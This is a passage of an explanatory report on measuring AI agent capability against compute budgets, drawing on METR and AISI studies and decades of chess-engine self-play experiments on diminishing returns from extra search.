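This calculation also treats every percentage point as equally valuable. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. An evaluator can account for this by reporting −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This measure counts the "nines" of reliability, so going from 90% to 99% adds as much as going from 99% to 99.9%.

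### Metrics that compare the agent with a human

The **time horizon**, the human length of task that an agent completes half the time, rests on a pass-or-fail result for each task:

s(x₀) ≥ y₀

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and set token limits high enough for success rates to plateau. Without a plateau, the measured horizon depends on the token limit, as AISI has since found for cyber tasks.

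Pass-or-fail scoring also discards information, since scores of 10 and 49 both fail against a target of 50. METR's continuous version uses the agent's actual score and asks how much human effort would match it:

h⁻¹(s(x₀))

Agent A scores 50 with $100. The human needs $1,000, or ten hours, to match that. This human-equivalent figure still depends on the agent's budget, and it is undefined if the agent scores higher than any human.

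METR (2026) introduced the **expenditure horizon** to use the whole of both curves. It is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human with the same money:

max {x : s(x) ≥ h(x)}

This assumes that the curves eventually cross, because agents gain less than humans from extra spending at high budgets. METR thinks this describes current agents well but expects it to stop being true at some point. If our human had scored only 70 with $10,000, Agent B would have been ahead at every budget in the table, so it would have no finite horizon within that range.

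The metric is also unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. If the human had scored 80 instead of 90 with $10,000, Agent B's horizon would have risen from about $2,850 to $6,800. Agent A's would have risen only from $1,260 to $1,360, because its curve crosses the human's at a sharper angle. Human costs are also often hard to estimate. In METR's trial on a machine-learning problem called NanoGPT, a tenfold change in the assumed cost of human progress moved one model's horizon from $120 to $14,400.

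An alternative is the **expenditure saving**, the most money that an agent can save compared with paying a human for the same score:

max (h⁻¹(s(x)) − x)

Agent A does a task for $100 that costs the human $1,000, which saves $900. Agent B saves at most about $780, on a task that costs it $1,000 and the human $1,780. So Agent A saves more, even though its expenditure horizon is less than half as long. METR thinks the saving reflects economic value somewhat better, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

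Finally, the **human-relative cost** divides the human's cost of reaching a score by the agent's:

h⁻¹(y₀) / s⁻¹(y₀)

The ratio of human to agent cost at a chosen score still works as a measure when the agent beats humans at every budget, provided both can reach that score. But the ratio can vary greatly with the score chosen. The human costs ten times as much as Agent A at a score of 50, but only 1.3 times as much at 54, which Agent A needs $1,000 to reach.

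Here are the results for both agents:

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $100 | 50 | 30 | A |
| Score at $10,000 | 54 | 78 | B |
| Cost of reaching 50 | $100 | $460 | A |
| Cost of reaching 60 | never | $1,000 | B |
| Points gained from $1,000 to $10,000 | 0 | 18 | B |
| Adjusted score, task worth $2,000 | 45 | 25 | A |
| Adjusted score, task worth $100,000 | 53 | 68 | B |
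| Human time matched with $100 | 10 hours | 2.2 hours | A |
| Human time matched with $10,000 | 12.6 hours | 50 hours | B |
| Expenditure horizon | $1,260 | $2,850 | B |
| Expenditure saving | $900 | $780 | A |
| Human-relative cost at a score of 50 | 10 | 2.2 | A |
| Human-relative cost at a score of 54 | 1.3 | 2.0 | B |

A developer could truthfully advertise either agent as the better one. A customer who has the full curves could do better by using both. Sending half the tasks to Agent A at $100 each and half to Agent B at $1,000 each costs an average of $550 per task and completes 55% of the tasks. If the customer spent $550 on every task with a single agent, Agent A would complete about 53% and Agent B about 52%.

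### One long run or many separate runs

The cheapest way to draw a curve is to run an agent once with a large budget and see when it succeeded, as McFadyen and colleagues did. If run i first reaches its final credited score sᵢ after κᵢ tokens, its curve is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ, and 0 otherwise

and the overall curve is the average over all runs. Suppose an agent makes five attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 1, 3 and 8 million, and two fail. The curve rises to 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 8 million.

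A curve that plots the best result so far can never fall, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates were lower on most benchmarks. A user who can't tell which answer was best may therefore get less than the curve suggests. Keeping the best result can also make random variation look like progress. In METR's NanoGPT trial, the apparent gains of two older models disappeared when the researchers measured the models' solutions again.

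A curve from one long run can also mislead if the agent would have planned differently for a smaller budget, the problem METR raised. Computer scientists have studied this problem in other software. In *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) distinguished interruptible algorithms, which can give an answer whenever they are stopped, from contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance. A chess engine that searches one ply deep, then two, then three is interruptible. A contract algorithm may have no answer until its time is up, so the early part of a long run is little evidence of what it could do in a short one.

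A programmer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it for one minute, then two, then four, then eight. But someone who stops it just before the eight-minute run ends has waited almost 15 minutes for the result of a four-minute run. With longer runs, the worst-case ratio of total time to the length of the last finished run approaches four, and no other schedule on a single processor has a lower one. Not knowing the deadline can therefore waste up to three-quarters of the time.

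Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017), in *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform*, measured a similar effect in differential evolution, an optimisation method that improves a population of candidate solutions. They gave it a larger population when it had a larger budget. Versions with smaller budgets generally improved faster at the start, so the beginning of a long run understated what the method could do with a smaller budget. They therefore ran the method separately at budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each budget is twice the previous one, all the runs together use less than twice the largest budget.

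There is some evidence that language-model agents also depend on what they know about their budgets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited how many searches and page visits an agent could make, and told some agents after each step how many remained. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these results:

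| Agent | Limit per tool | Score | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told its budget | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Not told its budget | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| Not told its budget | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Told its budget | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

The agent that was informed of its budget did as well with 10 calls per tool as the uninformed agent did with 100. The uninformed agent rarely used a large allowance, tending to stop because it judged that it had found the answer or was stuck. Its score levelled off as the budget grew, while the informed agent's kept rising. An evaluator who saw only the uninformed agent's curve might have mistaken the effect of early stopping for the limit of the model's ability.

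The differences in the table are small, and the 12.6% has a margin of about 1.2 points. But telling agents their budgets also improved the score in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks tested with a limit of 100, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be luck. The agents also received advice on how to use their budgets, which may explain part of the gain.

Some agents may not make good use of information about their budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading agents could predict the budget they still needed. Stronger agents were not reliably better at this, with a correlation of only about 0.35 between the two abilities. Two models could therefore respond quite differently to the same message about their budget.

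One run can sometimes give a good estimate of the whole curve. *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (2024) describes an algorithm that decides how long a theorem prover should spend on each of its strategies. Running it once without a budget gave a good estimate of the results for a range of budgets, because a budget affected the algorithm's choices only when it was nearly used up. An evaluator of language models could check whether a single long run is enough by making separate runs at two or three budgets and seeing whether their results fall on its curve.

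### Buyers and regulators need one number

A company choosing a model, or a regulator deciding whether one needs stronger safeguards, cannot easily act on a page of graphs for every benchmark. METR accepts part of this objection and defends the expenditure horizon as a useful way to summarise a curve in one number, even though that number is sensitive to assumptions about human costs.

A published curve lets each reader find the score for the budget they care about. A company that can spend $100 per task can read off the score at $100. A regulator can ask whether a model can complete a particular attack for less than $10,000. If the tests stopped at $1,000, the regulator also needs to know whether the score was still rising at that point.

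Kapoor and colleagues found that the NovelQA benchmark can mislead buyers about cost. It asks all its questions about a novel at once, so a model that reads the entire book does so only once, whereas real users usually ask one question at a time. The main alternative, looking up relevant passages, was about as accurate. It cost less than a twentieth as much in realistic use, but half as much under NovelQA's procedure. The researchers concluded that buyers and model developers need different evaluations. Buyers need current prices, while developers who want to know why a model improved need a measure that doesn't change with the market.

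If one system's curve is above another's at every budget, a simple ranking is enough. Ranking is harder when the curves cross and nobody knows yet what budget a user will have. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) examines this problem for optimisation software. Averaging each system's score over all budgets would give a single number, but the paper points out that a common measure of this kind depends on the scale.

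Publishing an average over budgets in effect means deciding which budgets matter most, and for the invented agents that decision changes which one scores higher. If every tenfold increase in spending counts equally, Agent A averages about 50 and Agent B about 45. If every dollar counts equally, Agent B averages about 70 and Agent A about 54, because nine-tenths of the range lies between $1,000 and $10,000.

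### A curve still assumes one scaffold

A curve removes the need to choose a single budget, but the evaluator still has to choose a unit for measuring resource use and a scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars. The scaffold also greatly affected both cost and accuracy.

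McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one scaffold. This matters because a flat curve can reflect how an agent spends its tokens as well as what the model can do. On HealthBench, scores levelled off early within a single run, but when the researchers divided the same number of tokens among ten runs, the share of conversations with at least one answer above their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. A patient would not know which of the ten answers was best, so 78% isn't a realistic estimate of what users would get.

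An evaluator can partly deal with this by testing several scaffolds and plotting the best score at each budget. The curve is still a lower bound, because someone may later build a better scaffold. A score at one budget has the same weakness, so the objection justifies naming the scaffold beside the curve, but not going back to a single number.

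## How much does extra compute buy, and does the gain flatten?

Chess programmers measured capability against compute decades before anyone did so for language models. In an experiment published in 1982, Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play 20-game matches against itself. Both sides ran the same program on the same hardware, but one searched a ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 points against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version.

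### Newborn's rule

Monroe Newborn, a computer scientist, had compared programs' tournament results with the number of positions they searched. He suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. Thompson had measured plies, so comparing the two requires a conversion. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by 5.5, it costs

log₂ 5.5 ≈ 2.46 doublings

and should add about 246 points, or roughly 250.

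*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports an average gain of 246 points per ply in Thompson's first experiment, which covered three to eight plies. Thompson and Joe Condon, Belle's other builder, then ran a larger experiment in which every version from four to nine plies played all the others, and the average gain fell to 217 points. Newborn's rule held from four to six plies, but the deeper versions gained less than it predicted.

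The matches were too short to show whether this was a real decline. Within one standard error, the deficit was 156 to 362 points for the three-ply version and 89 to 269 for the four-ply version, so the gain per ply could have been the same. Thompson said in a 2005 oral history that the curve had to level off eventually, but that his tests were on its steep part and couldn't show where.

### Matches with thousands of games

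Other programmers repeated the experiment over the next 15 years. In Heinz's survey, the tests that varied depth found average gains of 195 to 246 points per ply. Two that varied speed or time found 109 and 156 points per doubling. Some of the tests showed hints of flattening, but in a test of the program The Turk, the gain per ply seemed to grow with depth. Heinz concluded that none of the experiments had enough games to settle whether the gain flattens.

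Self-play tests required more games than some people expected at the time. In *Suggested chess experiment*, Arsenault (1999) proposed a new test and guessed that 16 games per match would give 95% confidence. Heinz replied that it would take 500 to 1,000.

Heinz then ran such a test himself with Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine. He played seven matches between versions whose search depths differed by one ply, from 6 plies against 5 up to 12 against 11, with 1,050 to 3,000 games in each. The deeper side's advantage was 159 points in the first match and 169 in the second, then fell steadily to 84 in the last. He found with 95% confidence that the gains from 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those from 6 to 8.

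Kai Laskos measured the effect of computation directly by fixing the number of nodes that the engine Houdini 3 could search per move. One side always had twice as many as the other. The table gives seven of the twelve matches he reported in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*:

| Nodes per move | Gain in Elo | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 77% | 16% | 7% |
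| 16,000 against 8,000 | 237 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 179 | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 136 | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| 1,024,000 against 512,000 | 115 | 40% | 51% | 8% |
| 4,096,000 against 2,048,000 | 79 | 31% | 61% | 9% |
| 8,192,000 against 4,096,000 | 78 | 29% | 64% | 7% |

The twelve doublings multiplied the computation by 4,096 and added about 2,000 points in total. The first six doublings supplied two-thirds of that gain.

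A similar test of the engine Komodo 9.3 covered much slower games. It began with 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move and doubled the time eight times, with 3,000 games at each step. The gain per doubling fell from 144 points to 51, according to fastgm's *Doubling of time control*. In the last step, the side with more time spent about 50 seconds on each move. That step used about 5,700 hours of computer time, compared with 43 for the first, which helps explain why there is so little data on slow games.

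These results are easier to compare per doubling than per ply, because the amount of compute needed to search one ply deeper has changed. Belle needed about two and a half doublings for one more ply, while Komodo gained about 1.8 plies from a single doubling.

### How far the curve extends

Laskos found that a simple formula described his Houdini results well:

gain from doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

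where N is the number of nodes per move on the slower side. At 128,000 nodes it gives 131 points, close to the measured 136. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Laskos also fitted a more complicated formula and added up the gains it predicted from all further doublings. He estimated that a perfect engine would be about 1,700 points above Houdini's rating at 40 minutes for 40 moves. Another poster, Ajedrecista, did the same with the simpler formula and got about 1,400. The two formulas nearly agree over the range that Laskos tested, but their limits differ by about 300 points. Measurements taken while strength is still rising can therefore be good enough to predict the next doubling or two, but not to estimate the maximum reliably.

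Newer engines may be much closer to a practical limit. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that doubling speed once added something like 70 points but now gained top engines "almost 0". In one tester's results from March 2026, Stockfish 18 was rated only 10 points higher on four cores than on two, with about 90% of its games drawn. The gain was still larger than the margin of error of about 2 points on each rating.

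### Fewer mistakes and more draws

The gain flattens partly because a stronger engine has fewer mistakes left to correct. Stockfish's developers tested this by giving successive versions of their engine 20% more time in very fast games. Stockfish 7 gained about 38 points from the extra time, while the stronger Stockfish 15 gained only 25 from the same starting time control.

HiTech's developers found a similar pattern when they compared the 1980s chess machine with LoTech, a version with much less chess knowledge. LoTech gained 232 points per ply and HiTech 195, though the matches had only 16 games each. Deeper search could make up for missing knowledge. In the results Robert Hyatt posted in Arsenault's thread, LoTech searching nine plies scored 9.5 out of 16 against HiTech searching six.

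With deeper search, the number of mistakes doesn't necessarily fall as fast as the rating gain does. Hyatt and Newborn had the engine Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and recorded how often it switched to a new best move. From 9 plies onwards, the rate stayed at about 15% to 17% per ply. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% in his own engine at depths of up to 16 plies. Deeper searches changed the move just as often, so either the changes mattered less or many were between moves of nearly equal value.

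Draws are a second cause. In Heinz's matches, the deeper version lost about 11% of its games at almost every depth. As depth increased, its share of wins fell from 56% to 36%, while draws rose from 31% to 52%. The Houdini results show the same pattern. With extra search, the opponent had become good enough to draw positions that it would previously have lost.

This part of the flattening depends on the openings used, since unbalanced openings produce fewer draws and larger Elo differences. A curve measured from balanced openings therefore understates how much the engine's moves have improved.

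### Eight processors or eight times as long

A tournament entrant usually gets more computation from additional processors, not a longer clock, and some of it goes to waste. Stockfish's developers measured the loss at 10+0.1. Eight threads (parallel streams of work, each normally on its own core) beat one thread by 327 points. But eight threads lost by 66 points to one thread that had eight times as long. Eight times the time was therefore worth about 327 + 66 = 393 points, and the eight threads achieved

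327 / 393 ≈ 83%

of that gain. At 60+0.6 the result was 82%, in a test that *SMP SF Formula*, a TalkChess thread, dates to before Stockfish adopted a neural network.

This is a share of the rating gain, not of the computing power. Eight times the time is three doublings. If each is worth the same, 83% of the gain corresponds to about 2.5 doublings, or a speed-up of

2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

so the engine made effective use of about 70% of the eight threads' power. Since later doublings are worth less, the 66-point deficit represents a little more lost speed than this calculation assumes, and the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

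The loss is smaller with fewer threads. In the 3,000-game matches that fastgm reported in *Stockfish 8*, two threads were 6 points weaker than one thread with twice the time, and four threads were 18 points weaker than one with four times the time. Laskos converted these deficits into speed-ups of 1.91 and 3.52. The first match has a margin of error of 5 points, so the speed-up from two threads could be between about 1.84 and 1.98.

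Both figures fit Amdahl's law, a standard formula for the speed-up from n processors when only a share p of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 95.5% of Stockfish's work can run in parallel (p = 0.955), Amdahl's law gives a speedup over one thread of about 6.1 times with eight threads and 13.4 times with 32. It also implies that no number of threads could make Stockfish more than about 22 times as fast.

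Later tests by Stockfish's developers suggest that there is no such fixed limit. They gave each side a budget of nodes and measured how many more nodes a parallel search needed to play as well as a single thread. At their largest budget, 64 threads needed about twice as many, which is a 32-fold speed-up if the machine searches nodes 64 times as fast with 64 threads. The share of wasted nodes also shrank as the budget grew. The developers project an efficiency of 80% or higher for TCEC, which has more than 300 threads and very slow games, but this extrapolates to budgets about 2,000 times larger than any they tested.

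### Hex, where nobody can draw

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) studied scaling in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of pieces. One player always succeeds, so there are no draws. Jones trained AlphaZero-style players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, which are small enough that he could compare the results with perfect play.

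With very little compute, the players were no better than random. Beyond a certain point, they gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, or about 150 per doubling, until they levelled off at perfect play. Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

A researcher testing on a small board would quickly reach the flat part of this curve, but on a larger board the same budgets might all fall on the steep part and show no sign of a limit. Some earlier work on tree search is consistent with this. *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?* reports that earlier experiments found a steady gain per doubling of thinking time in Hex but a plateau in Go.

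Jones's 500 points came from training compute, but he also varied how much his players searched before each move. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts for language models imply a similar factor, 14, although he reports 25.

### AISI's seven benchmarks

In June 2026, AISI published the broadest test so far of how language models respond to larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with 398 tasks in total. Each model attempted each task ten times, which makes about 24,000 attempts. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether its answers were right. The researchers also added existing results from two cyber benchmarks, with five attempts per task, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

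All the models used the same simple scaffold. When the text of an attempt grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary so that it could continue. An attempt ended when it used up its budget or when a second model judged that the first was repeating the same answer. In attempts with feedback, the first fully correct answer also ended the attempt.

The researchers compared each score at the expanded budget with the score at the upper end of what published evaluations normally allow. The last column of this table divides the gain by the size of the increase on a logarithmic scale:

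| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Expanded budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

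McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little to gain beyond typical budgets. TerminalBench's gain was small mostly because its budget grew by only 37%. Its score was rising almost as steeply as the score on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. HealthBench is a much better example of a flat curve, since its score barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

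The estimates are rough. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in this study, so consistently solving one more would raise a model's score by 8.3 points. The margins for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are also nearly as large as the gains, which suggests that some models benefited far more than others.

AISI's summary gives a 25% gain for the two software benchmarks, much larger than the paper's, because it starts from 1 million tokens, as The Decoder reports in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. The paper starts from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, by which point the models had already made most of that gain.

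### What the plateaus mean

All six models plateaued on HealthBench within the typical 16,000 tokens, by the researchers' threshold of one point per tenfold increase in tokens. None had plateaued on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. Results on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro varied by model.

Two of the five models stopped improving on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, within the test's budget of 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off near the bottom of the scale, apparently because it lacked the ability to get further. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, levelled off after completing most of the attack. A report that a model has stopped improving therefore means little without its score.

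On HealthBench without feedback, every attempt stopped because the model kept giving the same answer, as did 94% of attempts on FrontierMath. A higher token limit would not have changed those attempts. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts ran out of tokens, so a higher limit could have helped them.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested the nearest equivalent of adding processors. They divided a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the full budget, this raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, one long attempt did better on the software tasks, because a tenth of the tokens was too little to finish the work. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better only when they had at least 23 million tokens in total.

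Unlike the threads of a chess engine, separate attempts can't use one another's results. With ten attempts, someone also has to recognise which answer is right.

### Cyber tasks

AISI had found steadier gains in a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular. They tested models on cyber tasks with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (passes through the agent's loop). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

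AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 100% would take another 13 doublings, or about 8,200 times as many tokens. AISI's most expensive attempts cost a little under $60, so an attempt with 8,200 times as many tokens would cost nearly $500,000. That is less than the $10 million Brown thinks a state could spend on a task, but far more than evaluators normally spend. The trend would probably end before then, because some tasks may be impossible for the model at any budget.

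AISI also suggests finding the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success. This number tends to fall at first, as the model gets enough tokens to finish some tasks, and then rises as longer attempts become less productive. The method suits someone who wants to use as few tokens as possible for each success, but it can pick a budget too small to show what a model can do. In AISI's example, if every attempt used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger one. Choosing the smaller budget would miss five-sixths of the successes that the larger one produces.

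These results may not apply to other kinds of work. AISI notes that METR's tests suggest the gains stop at high budgets for some software tasks.

### Comparing games with agent tasks

Chess gains shrink with each doubling of compute, while AISI's cyber gains stayed about the same. Part of this difference comes from the scales. Chess gains are measured in Elo, which is based on the odds of winning. AISI's are measured in percentage points, and equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in odds. If we treat each task as an opponent and convert AISI's example to Elo, the first doubling, from 5% to 10.4%, adds 137 points, and the last, from 24.6% to 30%, adds 47. A straight line on AISI's graph would therefore flatten if it were plotted in Elo.

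Near the top of the scale, a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in strength. An improvement from 90% to 95% is worth 130 Elo points, as much as an improvement from 50% to 68%. Before concluding that extra compute has stopped helping, an evaluator should check whether the score is just too close to 100% to rise much further.

A more basic difference is that agent tasks need a minimum amount of compute. A chess engine can produce a legal move almost immediately and then improve on it. An agent that needs to read a large program, change it and test the result may produce no useful result until it has used millions of tokens. The link AISI found between tokens and human working time uses this minimum, measured as the fewest tokens any agent needed on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks.

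A benchmark score can therefore rise with the budget for two reasons. More thinking may help the agent with a task it would otherwise get wrong, as deeper search helps a chess engine. Or the agent may now have enough tokens to finish a longer task it already knew how to do. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that only the first should count as inference scaling. A person also needs more time for a bigger job, so the agent's cost relative to a human's can stay the same even as its token use grows.

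An evaluator can tell whether extra tokens let an agent do more work or do the same work better by plotting score against tokens for each task length. If scores stop rising at 5 million tokens on one-hour tasks and at 50 million on ten-hour tasks, the extra tokens mainly let the agent do more work. If scores on one-hour tasks are still rising at 50 million, the agent is getting better results on the same work, which is closer to an engine gaining Elo from a faster machine.

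## Does a larger budget change who is ahead?

When two systems' capability curves cross, a test at one budget can't show which is better at another. If the curves spread apart without crossing, a test at a small budget ranks the systems correctly but understates the leader's advantage at larger budgets.

### Knowledge against depth

In 1990, Hans Berliner and colleagues compared HiTech with the less knowledgeable LoTech at search depths from four to nine plies. LoTech gained 37 more rating points per extra ply than HiTech did, so the gap between them slowly narrowed as depth increased.

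LoTech, searching nine plies, narrowly beat HiTech, searching six, by the equivalent of 66 Elo points. Three more plies would have added about 585 points to HiTech, so LoTech was about 520 points behind at equal depth. LoTech closed that gap by 37 points per ply, so it would have needed another 14 plies to catch up, even if neither program's gains had shrunk with depth.

Even the difference in slope is doubtful. A single 16-game match has a standard error of almost 90 points, and Heinz considered the results statistically insignificant. Andreas Junghanns, who studied the same question in Alberta, refused to draw any conclusion from the results. He wrote in an online discussion started by Jouni Uski that one crucial data point was an estimate and another seemed to be an anomaly.

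In the same discussion, Robert Hyatt remembered the opposite, that extra depth had helped HiTech more, and cited the step from nine to ten plies as an example. He didn't have the paper in front of him, and by Heinz's account the experiment stopped at nine plies, so Hyatt probably misremembered. Junghanns's own research agreed with the direction of Heinz's figures. He had found that programs with worse knowledge benefit more from search and reach diminishing returns later.

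### New engines on old machines

Engines from different decades offer a wider range of software and hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, hippke measured the overhang in chess by estimating how well Stockfish 8 would have played on 1990s computers. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for some ability but nobody has written good enough software.

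The experiment ran on a modern computer and limited how many nodes Stockfish could search in each game. Stockfish 8 played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines with known ratings. hippke then used old benchmark results to convert each node limit into a processor speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and to work out when such processors came on sale.

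Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400 on 2019 hardware and 2850, roughly Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 from 1994 reached about 70 MIPS at 100 MHz, so with the right software, a desktop computer might have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish 8 and the engines of the time was equivalent to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

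The estimate for 1994 is rough. hippke kept memory constant, although few computers then had as much as a modern engine normally uses. The speed conversion could also be wrong by up to 50%. Stockfish lost an average of about 52 points each time its speed halved, and more at the slow end, so this error could change its rating by perhaps 100 points. Kasparov's rating is also hard to compare with an engine's, because his comes from games against people and an engine's comes mostly from games against other engines.

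On even slower machines, from the era of the 386 processor, the gap between Stockfish 8 and older engines narrowed because, according to hippke, no algorithm can do much on a very slow computer. The curves of old and new engines spread apart as computers became faster but did not cross.

Leela Chess Zero's curve did cross Stockfish 8's. On a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s, Leela would have reached a rating of about 3000, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half as much compute to reach the same rating. On modern graphics processors, neural-network engines can beat conventional engines of Stockfish 8's generation. However, the type of processor changes between the two cases as well as the amount of compute, and some old computers could not have run a large neural network at all.

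### Old engines on new machines

In July 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how much of the progress in chess engines came from adapting them to bigger computers. He asked hippke to run the experiment in the other direction, with an old engine on modern hardware, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose that R(engine, machine) is the rating of an engine on a particular machine. Testing a new engine on an old machine gives

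R(new, old) − R(old, old)

which is how much the better software would have been worth at the time. Testing an old engine on a new machine gives

R(new, new) − R(old, new)

which is how much it is worth today. The two differences are equal only if both engines gain the same number of points from the faster machine. If programmers have designed the new engine for large computers, it will gain more from them and the second difference will be greater. The narrowing gap on 386-era machines suggests that this has happened in chess.

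In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke first matched Rebel 6, a strong 1990s engine, against Stockfish 14. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that the gap is very large but not how large, because an even weaker engine would also have lost every game.

hippke then chose two versions of Stockfish eight years apart, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Stockfish ran about eight times as fast on a good desktop processor from 2021 as on one from 2013, and giving Stockfish 3 that much extra compute was worth 189 points.

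From this, hippke concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress. The calculation divided 189 by the rating difference between the two versions, which was 631 points in Stockfish's own tests and 379 on the CCRL list. But both of those sources compare engines on equal hardware, so their figures contain only the gain from software. The total improvement, from the old version on the old machine to the new version on the new one, is the sum of the two gains. Hardware's share is therefore

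189 / (189 + 379) ≈ 33%

using CCRL's figure, or

189 / (189 + 631) ≈ 23%

using Stockfish's. Another way to divide the credit is to count doublings of compute. Hardware supplied three doublings (a factor of eight) and software the equivalent of five (a factor of 32), which gives hardware 38%. All three estimates come from games of 30 seconds or less, so the split could be different in slower games.

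### Newer language models pull away

Newer language models show a similar pattern to newer chess engines. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, the length of cyber task it could complete with 80% reliability, at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at the smaller budget to about 4 hours at the larger one. For the best current models, the fitted trend rose from about 2 hours to 14.

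The budget also affected how fast the technology seemed to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. To see what this means, suppose that time horizons double every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, the rate AISI had estimated earlier over a longer period. A trend 60% steeper would double them every

4.7 / 1.6 ≈ 2.9 months

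After a year, horizons would have grown about 6-fold on the slower trend and 17-fold on the faster one. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget would have ranked old and new models in roughly the right order but badly underestimated the rate of progress.

McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it writes when it solves them.

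Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, most of all on FrontierMath and the narrow cyber tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models could have looked inefficient because they solved harder tasks, which take more tokens. The researchers checked this by looking only at tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

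Larger budgets widen the gap because the gains in reach were mostly on harder tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most newer models did. Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets, so on average they scored higher at both small and large budgets.

Some of the largest differences between models appear at budgets that few evaluators can afford. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research institute Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Using up to a billion tokens, a recent model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

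### Where the order changes

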